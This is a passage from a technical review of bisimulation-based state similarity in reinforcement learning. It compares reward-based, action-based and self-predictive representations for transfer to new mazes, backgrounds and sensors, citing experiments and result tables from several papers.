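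The evidence for collapse itself is weaker. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, every method without intrinsic rewards scored close to zero. These included SAC, which doesn't use reward-based similarity, so the failure may reflect a lack of exploration. Combining limited length with intrinsic rewards solved the task, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and more stable. On a sparse-reward task from the DeepMind Control Suite with background videos, DBC made no progress, while the version with all three remedies learned the task.

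None of the remedies compares the best actions in two states. Intrinsic rewards separate states that differ in how surprising they are, and inverse dynamics preserves information about the action the agent took, which needn't be a good one. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also warn that discarding information that seems irrelevant in training could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

The system in *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) plans with a model of how images change. It learns from recorded data without rewards, so it compares states only by their predicted next states. With no reward difference in the recursion, setting the distance between all states to zero always solves it. Toso and colleagues note that a network can minimise this loss by mapping every state to one point, so they add a term that forces the representations to vary.

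The usual version of such a term requires variation in every dimension of the representation. But they found that most of the variation in their image features came from the background and layout, so this requirement could preserve what they wanted to remove. Their version requires variation only in directions that the background doesn't dominate. The designer's choice of these directions therefore partly determines which states the representation distinguishes, as differences in reward do in an ordinary bisimulation metric.

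### Learning distances from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps. If all rewards are zero, complete data forces all distances between states to be 0, but when the data has gaps, a network can satisfy the distance formula with distances that are far too large.

Zang and colleagues give an example in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A dataset contains one step from each of two states, and no steps from the states that follow. Both recorded steps earn 0. Suppose the true distances are all 0 and γ = 0.9. A network could put the two states 9 apart and the two next states 10 apart. These distances fit the formula exactly, because 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. Nothing in the dataset corrects the 10, so the training error is 0 while the true error is 9.

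The same gap exists in zero-shot transfer, so a low training error is weak evidence that the network's distances are right in a new environment.

Zang and colleagues tried to measure the two errors with a trained simulated robot. They recorded 10,000 steps and kept between 100 and 2,000 at random, so most next states were missing by design. The mean squared training error was between 0.0009 and 0.0032. The mean squared true error was about 0.29 and did not fall as the dataset grew. But they calculated the true error from differences in value, assuming that these equal the true distances when nothing is random. That assumption fails in the two chains, where x0 and y1 differ by 1.1 in value but are 2.9 apart. Some of the measured error may therefore come from using differences in value as the target.

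To remedy this, Zang and colleagues change how the network averages over samples. They give a weight of τ to distances that are too small and 1 − τ to those that are too large. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, as in ordinary squared error, and the result is the usual average. As τ approaches 1, the result approaches the largest distance over all pairs of actions in the dataset, which brings back some of the pessimism of the all-action metric. In their tests with SimSR, τ = 0.6 worked best, and performance dropped sharply at 0.7.

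This doesn't remove the problem in the example, since an error of 0 remains 0 whatever its weight, but it did help in practice. Zang and colleagues trained the representation first, froze it, and trained a policy on eight datasets of recorded images from two simulated walking and running robots. The table shows average scores over the eight datasets, with three runs each.

| Representation | Average score |
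|---|---|
| Inverse model (predicts the action taken) | 389 |
| DRIML (tells consecutive images from random pairs) | 390 |
| CURL (matches altered copies of an image) | 428 |
| HOMER (also tells consecutive images from random pairs) | 446 |
| MICo | 339 |
| MICo with unequal weights | 406 |
| SimSR | 438 |
| SimSR with unequal weights and rescaled rewards | 512 |

The unequal weights alone account for MICo's gain. SimSR also used the rescaled rewards that had kept it from failing in the tests on robot measurements, so the weights, the rescaling, or both could explain its gain. Before these changes, both methods did worse than HOMER, which learns its representation without rewards.

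### Predicted rewards with noise

A more recent remedy for collapse replaces the observed rewards with predictions. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution of rewards for each state and action. They measure the reward gap between two states by taking the absolute differences between random draws from the two distributions and then averaging them, the same order as in the revised metric of Zhang and colleagues.

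Liang and colleagues keep σ at or above a fixed minimum, so the draws differ even where all real rewards are 0. The difference between two independent draws with the same mean has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and its average size is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. They use this to prove that the average distance between states without rewards is greater than 0.

The proof rules out a distance of zero everywhere, but it doesn't show that the distances are informative. Suppose the network predicts the same μ and σ in every state. Each pair then has a reward gap of 1.13σ, and a single constant solves the recursion for all pairs:

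d = 1.13σ / (1 − γ).

With σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every state is at distance 11.3 from every state, including itself. The states no longer coincide, but these distances are no more informative than zeros would be. Any useful information has to come from differences between the predictions.

The training target helps create such differences. The network predicts the discounted sum of rewards over several steps, not just the next reward, so a single success also affects the predictions for the states that led up to it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the network may also predict rewards for similar states that haven't earned any. Neither effect can begin until the agent finds its first reward.

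Their full method, TEB, also gives the agent a bonus reward for exploring. They tested it on six Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm learns from images and receives few rewards, with three runs per task. The table gives each method's best success rate, in per cent, on three of the tasks and the average over all six. RAP is an earlier bisimulation method also designed to prevent collapse, and ICM rewards the agent for surprising outcomes.

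| Method | Push-back | Stick-pull | Box-close | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 0.0 | 71.5 | 97.3 | 71.2 |
| RAP | 65.0 | 62.7 | 97.0 | 71.9 |
| TEB | 98.4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 94.3 |

Liang and colleagues separated the metric from the bonus by turning off the bonus and comparing predicted rewards with real ones on three tasks. Predicted rewards did better on most of them. Adding the representation to ICM and another exploration method improved both. The metric therefore seems to help, although these tests again measure learning speed, not transfer.

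A second set of tests, in mazes without rewards, provides little evidence about representations, because the agent received its coordinates directly and Liang and colleagues did not train a representation there. TEB visited 87 per cent of one maze in 100,000 steps, compared with 71 per cent for the best rival. Without rewards, the only informative part of the bonus is the distance between the agent's predicted next position and the average predicted position in a batch of steps.

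The PSM doesn't shrink when rewards are rare, because a single reward at the end of a task can determine the best action at every earlier step. But an agent that hasn't found the reward doesn't know those actions, so it can't compute the PSM.

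## Unseen mazes: comparing actions instead of rewards

Recorded actions are easier to collect than the optimal actions the PSM requires. A robot wandering through a maze records thousands of short movements, each a correct way to get from one spot to the next. A method from 2026 compares these movements instead of rewards, and learns skills in one maze that also work in others.

### Tasks with a goal

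In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives its current state and a goal, such as a position in the maze or a picture of an open drawer. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues extended the on-policy bisimulation metric to this setting in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their metric compares one state-goal pair with another. The reward is 1 for a step that reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. They wanted the agent to draw analogies, so that if it can dice a carrot, it treats dicing a radish as the same job.

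This reward mostly reflects how long the agent takes to reach the goal. Suppose that nothing is random and the episode ends at the goal. An optimal agent that starts m steps from its goal earns 0 for m − 1 steps and then 1. If one state-goal pair is m steps apart and another is n steps apart, the distance between the pairs is 0 if m = n, and γᵐ⁻¹ + γⁿ⁻¹ otherwise. Walking 10 steps north is therefore at distance 0 from walking 10 steps east, even though none of the moves match. But it is 1.82 from walking 11 steps north at γ = 0.99, even though the first ten moves are the same. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the number of steps "a determining factor in how close two tasks are".

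Their method still did well in their own tests, in which a simulated robot arm moved drawers and pressed buttons in scenes it hadn't seen before. With drawers alone, the method succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts, against 48 per cent for the best competing method. When videos played in the background, the figures were 45 and 28 per cent. With both drawers and buttons but no video, a competing method that learns to reconstruct images did better, succeeding in 52 per cent of attempts against 44 per cent for theirs.

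These scenes came from the same random generator as the training scenes, so they varied in the same ways. The network also seems to have kept more information than the metric requires. In the examples Hansen-Estruch and colleagues show, the nearest neighbour of a task is the same job in a different-looking scene, not just any job of the same length.

### Step counts and walls

The number of steps to a goal depends on where the walls are. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall might be 40 steps apart in one maze and 2 steps apart in another where the wall has a gap.

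Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, built a method called HILP directly on step counts. If every step costs 1 until the agent reaches its goal, the optimal value without discounting is minus the number of steps needed. HILP uses this to learn a representation φ in which the distance between two states approximates the number of steps between them. It then learns skills, which are policies that take a direction z as an extra input. The reward for a skill is

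r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

so the agent earns more the further it moves in direction z within the representation. HILP needs no rewards in its data, but Park and colleagues assume that the environment works the same way at test time as in training. A moved wall breaks this assumption.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested HILP and five other methods on mazes. All six reached 100 per cent success when the layout stayed fixed, but only one did well on new layouts. That method learns a model of how actions change the state, then plans with it. It ran about 100 times slower than the others.

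Step counts can't fully explain the failures, because one of the failed methods just imitates the actions recorded on the way to a goal. Like the others, that policy received the whole maze as input, so it could memorise where to turn. A transferable skill also needs an input that leaves out the maze's layout.

### From recorded actions to skills

Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, try to meet both requirements, with recordings from a single maze and no rewards. Their method, USB+ATR, has four stages. (ATR stands for "action-aware temporal representation" and USB for "unsupervised skill discovery using bisimulation".)

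**The pair embedding.** A network ψ turns each pair of a state and a goal into a vector. Training adjusts it so that, for recorded actions a₁ and a₂,

‖ψ(s₁, g₁) − ψ(s₂, g₂)‖ ≈ ‖a₁ − a₂‖ + γ · ‖ψ(s₁′, g₁) − ψ(s₂′, g₂)‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. This is the goal-conditioned metric with the difference in rewards replaced by the difference in actions. Two walks north now get similar vectors wherever they take place, and a walk north and a walk east get different ones.

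Unlike the optimal actions in the PSM, the recorded actions may be poor ways to reach a distant goal. This hardly matters for a goal one step away, because the recorded action did lead from s to s′, even if the agent was wandering aimlessly. Later actions are less reliable, and on the lowest-quality data Abbasfar and colleagues got better results by setting γ to 0, which compares only the next action.

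**The temporal representation.** A second network, φ, gives every single state a position. It is trained only on neighbouring states, to satisfy

φ(s) − φ(s′) ≈ ψ(s, s′) − c,

where c is the average of ψ(s, s), the vector for a task that is already complete. Subtracting c centres the vectors, so that steps north and steps south can point in opposite directions. Because each state has only one position, the displacements around any loop must add up to zero. The network therefore can't always give the same action exactly the same displacement, and where it deviates depends on the surroundings, for example on a wall that blocks the way.

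**The dynamics-based representation.** The third network, β, places two states close together if the same action has the same effect in both. It follows another bisimulation formula:

‖β(s₁) − β(s₂)‖ ≈ ‖[φ(s₁′) − φ(s₁)] − [φ(s₂′) − φ(s₂)]‖ + γ · ‖β(s₁′) − β(s₂′)‖.

Like the all-action metric, it compares two states under the same action, but it averages over actions instead of taking the worst case. Since the data rarely contains the same action in both states, a learned model of the dynamics predicts the next states. For a four-legged robot, β mostly reflects posture, so states with similar postures get similar vectors even when they are far apart in the maze.

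The last stage trains the skill policy with HILP's reward, using the new φ. The policy receives β(s) and the direction z, but not the full state. It can't easily learn to turn left at a particular corner, because β(s) contains little information about which corner the robot has reached.

In an informal test, Abbasfar and colleagues assigned four of the skills to the arrow keys, and a person used them to steer the robot through a maze it had never been in.

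### Results on new layouts

The main experiments used two simulated agents, a point that moves in two dimensions (pointmaze) and a four-legged robot called an ant (antmaze). The agents trained on three kinds of data. "Navigate" data comes from a noisy expert, "stitch" data consists of shorter runs that the agent has to combine, and "explore" data covers the maze well but with very poor movements.

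In the first test, the skills stayed fixed and a high-level controller learned by trial and error in the new maze which skill to choose every few steps. The comparison methods were HILP and OPAL; OPAL learns skills by imitating recorded action sequences. The table gives average success rates in per cent across medium and large mazes, with three new layouts of each size and five runs per layout.

| Agent and data | OPAL | HILP | USB+ATR |
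|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmaze, navigate | 15 | 42 | 96 |
| Pointmaze, stitch | 11 | 20 | 79 |
| Antmaze, navigate | 94 | 51 | 88 |
| Antmaze, stitch | 99 | 62 | 84 |
| Antmaze, explore | 1 | 86 | 68 |
| Average | 44.1 | 52.3 | 82.9 |

USB+ATR has by far the highest average, but another method scored higher in five of the ten combinations of agent, data and maze size. OPAL did better on antmaze with navigate and stitch data, and HILP did better in large antmazes with explore data, scoring 93.3 per cent against 51.7 for USB+ATR. On antmaze alone, the averages are 80 for USB+ATR, 66 for HILP and 65 for OPAL. USB+ATR's strength is that it never fails badly. OPAL's results suggest that recorded actions can transfer well without any bisimulation metric if they are good enough to copy.

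This test measures only whether the skills transfer, because the controller practised in each maze, for up to 500,000 steps in each medium maze and 800,000 in each large one. But a controller that practised without the skills succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

A second test allowed no further training. The agent instead received 50,000 states sampled from the new maze and used them to plan a route. (This is therefore not zero-shot transfer in the strict sense.) Abbasfar and colleagues ran the same kind of test on new tasks in the training maze, which makes it possible to see how much each method loses when the walls move:

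| Antmaze data and size | HILP, training maze | HILP, new mazes | USB+ATR, training maze | USB+ATR, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, medium | 77.0 | 18.2 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| Navigate, large | 55.0 | 1.2 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Stitch, medium | 68.2 | 17.2 | 72.1 | 68.6 |
| Stitch, large | 61.0 | 3.0 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

HILP lost most of its success in the unseen mazes, while USB+ATR lost very little. This is the study's best evidence that step counts make an agent depend on the maze it was trained in. However, the result compares whole systems, since the two methods also use different planners and give their policies different inputs.

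In pointmaze, two standard goal-conditioned methods, GCIQL and QRL, did better than USB+ATR in all four settings. GCIQL reached 99.7 per cent on large mazes with stitch data, compared with 52.5 per cent for USB+ATR. Abbasfar and colleagues attribute this to the point's simple state, whose two coordinates are enough to plan with directly.

### Why the reward-based embedding scored zero

Abbasfar and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. They did this only in large antmazes with navigate data and a high-level controller. In the table, φ is the representation that defines the skills' directions.

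| Policy input | Source of φ | New tasks, training maze | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | step counts (HILP) | 71.7 | 44.9 |
| Full state | actions | 57.6 | 25.1 |
| β | step counts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| β | goal-reaching rewards | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| β | raw state | 44.2 | 28.4 |
| β | actions (USB+ATR) | 66.4 | 83.9 |

With the reward-based embedding of Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, the success rate on new mazes was 0 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for the full method. The same agent also scored 0 on new tasks in the maze it had trained in. Since the embedding failed altogether in this pipeline, we can't judge from this experiment how well it transfers.

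Abbasfar and colleagues explain the failure in an appendix. The third stage needs a φ in which the same actions produce the same displacement wherever the dynamics are the same. Representations based on step counts or goal-reaching rewards lack this property, so β can't learn which states are alike. This is plausible, but it explains poor transfer better than total failure. If β had accurately recorded the different displacements, it would have kept information about the robot's location, which should have helped in the training maze.

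For the reward-based version, the metric suggests a simpler cause. If ψ matched the metric exactly, ψ(s, g) would depend only on the number of steps from s to g. In an open maze, the way back is as long as the way there, so both trips would have the same centred vector v. The state representation would then have to satisfy φ(g) − φ(s) = v and φ(s) − φ(g) = v, which is possible only if v = 0. If both trips are equally common in the data, the squared error is smallest when φ(s) = φ(g). Every state would then have the same φ, every skill would earn a reward of 0, and the agent would learn nothing useful in any maze. Measuring how far apart the learned φ places the states would show whether this happened.

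The two methods may also have differed in more than whether they compared actions or rewards. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues centre their vectors by subtracting ψ(g, g) for the goal, rather than an average over all states. When Abbasfar and colleagues used that term in their own action-based method, success in the planning test fell from 66.3 to 0.4 per cent. If the reward-based version kept it, the term alone could have caused the failure. A fairer test would replace only the difference in actions with a difference in rewards, then tune the centring for each version.

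The other rows show that comparing actions alone isn't enough. When the policy received the full state, the action-based φ did worse on new mazes than step counts, at 25.1 per cent against 44.9. It was useful in the mazes only in combination with β, which hides the layout from the policy. The PSM also needed the right training loss before it helped in the jumping task.

The method was less sensitive to errors in its model of the dynamics. With a much smaller network, the squared prediction error was about ten times as large and success on new mazes fell from 83.9 to 59.1 per cent, still above HILP's.

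### Grouping by value or by action

*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It uses a two-level agent, in which the upper level chooses a vector that describes the next waypoint and the lower level chooses actions to get there. The vectors are trained to predict value in one version and the lower level's actions in the other. The rest of the system is the same in both.

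Across 15 datasets, the average success rate was 17 per cent with values and 34 per cent with actions. In giant mazes with navigate data, using actions instead of values raised the success rate from 11 to 49 per cent for a simulated humanoid but left it at 48 per cent for an ant. Several of the largest gains came from tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, so the advantage isn't limited to mazes. But all the tests took place in the environments where the data was recorded, so they don't measure transfer.

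Wibault and colleagues warn against giving action-based representations to a value function, because it has to distinguish situations that differ only in value. They therefore give their value functions the original states and waypoints.

They also included one maze with random teleporters, where grouping by action scored 36 per cent and grouping by value 40, a difference within the margin of error. Abbasfar and colleagues tested only deterministic mazes and left random environments to future work. In a random environment, a recorded action may have reached the next state by luck, so it is not a reliable guide to how to get there. Their φ also assigns the same distance to a trip in either direction, which would be wrong in a maze with one-way doors.

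## New backgrounds and new sensors: where reward-based similarity can transfer

In the mazes, moving a wall changed the number of steps between a robot and its goal. The most favourable case for reward-based similarity is a change that affects only what the agent sees. If a technician fits the warehouse robot with a new camera or repaints the walls behind the aisles, each action still earns the same reward and leads to the same place. Every situation after the change therefore corresponds exactly to one from before it, with the same rewards and the same best actions.

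Suppose that each observation combines a task state, such as the robot's position, with an appearance, such as the lighting. Suppose also that rewards and movements depend only on the task state and the action, while the appearance changes on its own. Luo and colleagues prove that the all-action distance between two observations of the same task state is then 0. The two observations have the same reward under every action, and the shipping plan can pair each possible next observation from one with a next observation from the other that shows the same task state. The distance between them therefore stays at its starting value of 0 in every round of the calculation, so the "too restrictive" error can't occur between them.

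### Keeping only what affects reward

Many agents that learn from images are also trained to reconstruct each image from its representation. A self-driving car trained this way has to encode clouds and buildings along with the traffic. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced deep bisimulation for control (DBC) in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* to avoid this. They reasoned that a feature matters only if it affects the current reward or a later one. The position of the car ahead matters because a collision lowers the reward, but the car's colour doesn't matter.

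DBC trains its network to approximate on-policy bisimulation distances, and soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a policy from the resulting representations. Training SAC's critic also updates the network, so the metric only partly determines what the network encodes.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. A method that reconstructs images generally did best with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than that method and three others when real videos played behind the robot. They also trained DBC with coloured circles drifting across the background and tested it on videos without further training. They concluded that DBC had learned to ignore the background regardless of its content.

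In a driving simulator, an agent with five cameras had to make progress along a highway among 20 other vehicles. DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC alone and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and next representations without using a metric. But DBC's collisions were harder than DeepMDP's. The agents drove on the highway where they had trained, so the experiment shows that DBC can learn despite irrelevant details but doesn't test transfer to a new place.

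### New reward functions with the same causes

According to Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 4, a representation that reproduces bisimulation distances contains information about everything that causally affects the reward. They infer that it will also work for any new task whose reward depends on some of the same causes. A representation learned for walking should work for running, since both rewards depend on forward speed, but not for picking up objects, since the objects don't affect the walking reward.

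They tested this by freezing a representation learned for walking and training new policies on it for standing and running. Training succeeded on both tasks. This transfer is useful, but it isn't zero-shot, because the agent practised each new task.

A representation learned from one reward can fail on a new reward, even if the new reward depends only on a subset of the old causes. Suppose a robot can add a parcel to either of two bins, and its reward at each step is the total number of parcels in both. A state with two parcels on the left and one on the right is at all-action distance 0 from a state with one on the left and two on the right, because the totals stay equal whenever the robot takes the same actions in both. If the designer now rewards only the parcels on the left, the agent needs to know how many there are, but the representation doesn't contain that number.

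The on-policy metric can lose even more information. In the jumping task, a network that reproduced the metric's distances exactly would discard the obstacle's position, even though that position determines whether a jump earns the agent any further reward.

### Mirror-image states

The same error can occur in a task where only the background changes and every step gives an informative reward. In one standard test, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The reward depends on how far the pole leans and how far the cart is from the centre, but not on the direction in either case.

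A state in which the pole leans five degrees to the left has a mirror image in which it leans five degrees to the right. An optimal agent pushes in opposite directions in the two states, and the trajectories that follow are also mirror images. The rewards are therefore the same at every step, so the on-policy distance between the states is 0. But an agent that couldn't tell them apart would push the wrong way in one of them.

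Yet in the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, DBC scored 958 out of 1,000 on this task from images with a plain background. Its representation must therefore distinguish left from right, although the exact metric doesn't. SAC's critic is a likely reason, because it predicts the value of each possible action, and pushing left is good in one state and bad in the other. Predicting the next representation after a given push also requires knowing which way the pole leans. Good results with a bisimulation method may therefore depend on other parts of the training that correct the metric's errors.

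### When the on-policy metric separates twins

The on-policy metric also does not guarantee that twins are at distance 0. That is guaranteed only if the policy chooses the same action regardless of the background, and even an optimal policy may not do so.

Suppose the robot can hand over a parcel now for a reward of 1, or carry it to another dock and receive 1.11 one step later. With γ = 0.9, both options are worth 1, so a policy that hands the parcel over in daylight and carries it to the other dock under lamps is optimal. Its rewards are (1, 0) in daylight and (0, 1.11) under lamps, so the on-policy distance between the two observations is 1 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2. The all-action distance is 0 because only the light differs.

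The argument for on-policy methods is partly circular because it assumes a policy that ignores the background, which, as Luo and colleagues point out, is what the method is supposed to produce. Early in training, the agent's choices may depend on the background, and the metric then treats the background as relevant. In practice, errors also arise because the rewards come from a memory filled by older policies and the next states come from an imperfect model.

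### Measuring how much noise the network removes

Earlier studies mostly judged these methods by their final scores, which also depend on everything else in the agent. Luo and colleagues therefore measured the representations directly. They compared five metric-learning methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 task configurations:

- 200 in which random numbers accompany the robot's own measurements;
- 30 in which a fixed random formula mixes the random numbers into the measurements;
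- 84 with images, using the same kind of background in training and testing;
- 56 with images, using backgrounds in testing that the agent never saw in training.

The five methods were DBC, a version of DBC with length-limited representations, MICo, RAP and SimSR.

Their measure is the denoising factor. For each observation, they generate 16 twins with the same task state and different noise, and draw 16 other observations at random from the agent's experience. If P is the average distance between the representations of twins, and N is the average distance to the random observations, then

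denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P).

The factor is 1 if twins always have identical representations, and 0 if twins are as far apart on average as random pairs. If the average distance is 1 between twins and 3 between random pairs, the factor is 0.5.

A high denoising factor doesn't guarantee a useful representation. In the jumping task, the floor's height is irrelevant noise. A network that reproduced the on-policy metric exactly would ignore it and have a denoising factor of 1, but the agent still couldn't tell when to jump. The factor measures whether the network ignores noise, but it measures only on average whether the network separates the states it should.

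### What the metric loss contributes

SimSR had the highest scores and denoising factors in most tasks with robot measurements, while RAP did best in most tasks with images. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. SAC and DeepMDP performed well, although neither uses a metric. The 2020 comparison on video backgrounds did not include SAC on its own.

To find out why SimSR did well, Luo and colleagues tried adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each representation to a standard mean and spread. They used six tasks with 32 strong random signals added to the measurements. The table gives average scores over the six tasks, out of 1,000.

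| Method | Uses a metric | Original | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC, length-limited | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP's average more than doubled and slightly exceeded SimSR's. SimSR gained nothing, probably because it already scales its representations to a fixed length. SimSR also learns to predict its next representation, and its performance fell sharply when Luo and colleagues stopped this prediction from shaping the network. So its success may come more from normalisation and self-prediction than from its metric.

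A separate test isolated the metric loss by training a second network on it alone, using data collected by a SAC agent whose actions the network didn't influence. The network filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only to predict its next representation. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the results further. These tests covered the same six tasks, with the same type of noise in training and testing, so they don't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

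RAP's success with images is not clear evidence for the metric either. Luo and colleagues used the settings from RAP's published code, where the weight on the angle between two representations is one millionth, and they note that this almost disables metric learning. The metric methods also took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as SAC per update on images.

Luo and colleagues suggest that self-prediction removes noise because the representation is smaller than the observation. The network has to discard some information, and the loss favours keeping what helps predict rewards and later representations. Unlike a metric, self-prediction doesn't require a particular distance between states, so it doesn't force states with equal rewards together.

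### Results on unseen backgrounds

The 56 configurations with unseen backgrounds come closest to the zero-shot setting. Luo and colleagues replaced the background in 14 tasks with photographs or videos, in grey or colour, and tested on different ones. The background covers more than 92 per cent of the pixels in every task.

Most earlier papers used greyscale videos, but even SAC lost little performance when these videos changed. A good score in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a metric helps. Coloured videos were considerably harder. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive with the metric methods throughout.

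All seven methods did badly on new photographs. In this setting, a single still image fills the background throughout training. In theory, the all-action distance between two observations of the same task state against different backgrounds is 0, but the network never trains on such a pair. Video backgrounds provide at least a thousand different frames, which makes it easier for the network to learn what to ignore.

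### Policies that see only rewards and actions

A more radical approach is to remove the images altogether. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) train policies whose only input is the history of rewards and actions. Such a policy can run unchanged in a new environment with different sensors, as long as the rewards, actions and movements stay the same.

Suppose an agent on a line receives a reward equal to minus its distance to a goal. If the reward is −3 and a step to the right changes it to −2, the goal is now two steps to the right. If the reward changes to −4, the goal is now four steps to the left. In two dimensions, the first reward only places the goal on a circle around the agent, and the agent needs at least two exploratory moves to locate it.

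The agent can't tell from a single reward whether the goal is to the left or to the right, just as it can't tell from equal rewards which way the pole is leaning. The on-policy metric compares only rewards, so it doesn't resolve this ambiguity. An agent whose policy also uses its past actions can resolve it by moving and observing the result.

Byrd and colleagues train a network with memory, partly by having it imitate an expert that sees the full state. They tested it on three tasks, with three training runs for each. It reached 95 per cent of the performance of a policy that sees the full state in a task with a point moving in a plane, 66 per cent in pole balancing and 70 per cent in a car-racing game.

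They then swapped the colours in each environment. Average scores went from 97.1 to 96.0 for the point, from 759 to 755 for the pole and from 775 to 716 for the car. The policy's input doesn't include colour, so these differences can only be due to chance. The test confirms that the policy runs unchanged, but it doesn't measure any learned ability to ignore colour.

The same racing policy also drove in a three-dimensional version of the game and steered a simulated wheeled robot through scans of two real buildings. Byrd and colleagues calculated the reward in the buildings from the robot's position relative to a recorded route, and they assume that a real robot could measure its position. The policy can therefore handle new sensors without difficulty, but someone still has to supply the reward.

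One solution is to estimate the reward from images. For pole balancing, Byrd and colleagues trained one network to estimate the reward and another to estimate the five-number state, each from 100,000 samples. With these estimates, the state-based policy's score fell from 915 to 189, roughly the level of random actions, while the reward-based policy's score fell only from 836 to 736. A single number is easier to estimate than five. Estimating the reward still requires labelled data from the new environment.

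Another option is to train a second policy, which acts from images, to imitate the reward-based one. In the three-dimensional racing game, the reward-based policy supplied the action to take in each state the image-based policy reached. The image-based policy was nearly optimal after 70,000 steps and did not need rewards as input.

### Where reward histories run out

The approach works less well as the number of dimensions grows. In versions of the point task, Byrd and colleagues measured performance as a percentage of the maximum:

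| Dimensions | Policy that sees the state | Policy that sees rewards and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 86.0 |
| 6 | 99.1 | 57.2 |

Each extra dimension requires more exploratory moves, while the history in this test had a fixed length.

Byrd and colleagues also offer a bound on the loss of value, Lε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the state that the policy could reconstruct from its history, and L is the fastest rate at which the optimal value changes between states. But this bound has the same weakness as the value guarantee for bisimulation. If every state has the same optimal value, L and the bound are both 0, but a policy that confuses states with different best actions still loses reward. A bound twice as large does hold if the value of each action changes at a rate of at most L.

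The method also needs informative rewards throughout the task. If an agent is rewarded only at the goal, it learns nothing from rewards on the way there, which is also why on-policy distances collapse before an agent finds any reward. Byrd and colleagues had to replace the racing game's sparse reward with one that depends on the car's heading and its distance from the next waypoint. Even frequent rewards aren't enough if they are uninformative, as in the jumping task, where they don't indicate when to jump.

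### Comparing actions across backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues tested policy similarity embeddings (PSEs), which group states by their optimal actions, on the same kind of problem. Their agents learned to control simulated robots with two background videos and were then tested on 30 unseen ones. The optimal policies weren't available, so Agarwal and colleagues computed the PSM from policies they had already trained with DrQ, which randomly crops the images. The table shows scores on unseen backgrounds after 500,000 steps, averaged over five runs. "Pretrained" means the agent began with one of the policies used to compute the PSM.

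| Task | DrQ | DrQ with PSEs | Pretrained DrQ | Pretrained DrQ with PSEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 747 | 821 | 748 | 805 |
| Swing up a pole | 582 | 749 | 689 | 753 |
| Cheetah, run | 220 | 308 | 219 | 282 |
| Reach a target | 931 | 955 | 943 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 549 | 789 | 709 | 829 |

PSEs improved every score, most of all in walking, which rose from 549 to 789. That gain overstates their benefit, because computing the PSM required 500,000 earlier steps of training. When the DrQ agent also started from that training, the gain fell from 240 points to 120.

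These experiments compare PSEs with image cropping, not with a reward-based metric, so they show that comparing actions helps on new backgrounds but not that it helps more than comparing rewards would. With ideal policies and distances, both approaches put twins at distance 0, so the difference between them should be smaller here than in the jumping task.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the PSM in linear control, where the best action is a weighted sum of the state's features and the penalty depends on the squares of the state and action. They added distractors, input features that predict the best action in the two training environments but mislead the agent elsewhere. Three other methods solved the training environments but failed with new distractors. One was designed to find rules that hold across environments, one used an oversized network, and one favoured policies with few non-zero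 weights. Merging pairs of states with a PSM distance near 0 gave almost optimal results, averaged over 100 runs.

Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that if the merging is exact, gradient descent produces a policy that ignores the distractors. An on-policy bisimulation metric would wrongly merge a state with its mirror image here, because squaring removes the sign and gives both the same cost at every step. The two states require opposite actions, so the PSM keeps them separate.

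Reward-based similarity can therefore transfer to a new camera or background under certain conditions. The rewards and movements must stay the same, and an on-policy method also needs a policy that doesn't react to the background. These conditions prevent the "too restrictive" error. To avoid the "too permissive" error, states with the same future rewards must also require the same actions, or another part of the training must keep them apart, as the critic probably does in pole balancing. The rewards must be informative throughout the task, and the training images must vary enough for the network to learn what to ignore.

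## Where similarity based on optimal actions fails

The policy similarity metric (PSM) separates states that need different actions and ignores reward differences that don't affect which action is best. This suits an agent that already has good actions to copy. But an agent that still has to learn from rewards can make mistakes if it treats two states as the same because their best actions match.

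### Merging states by their best action

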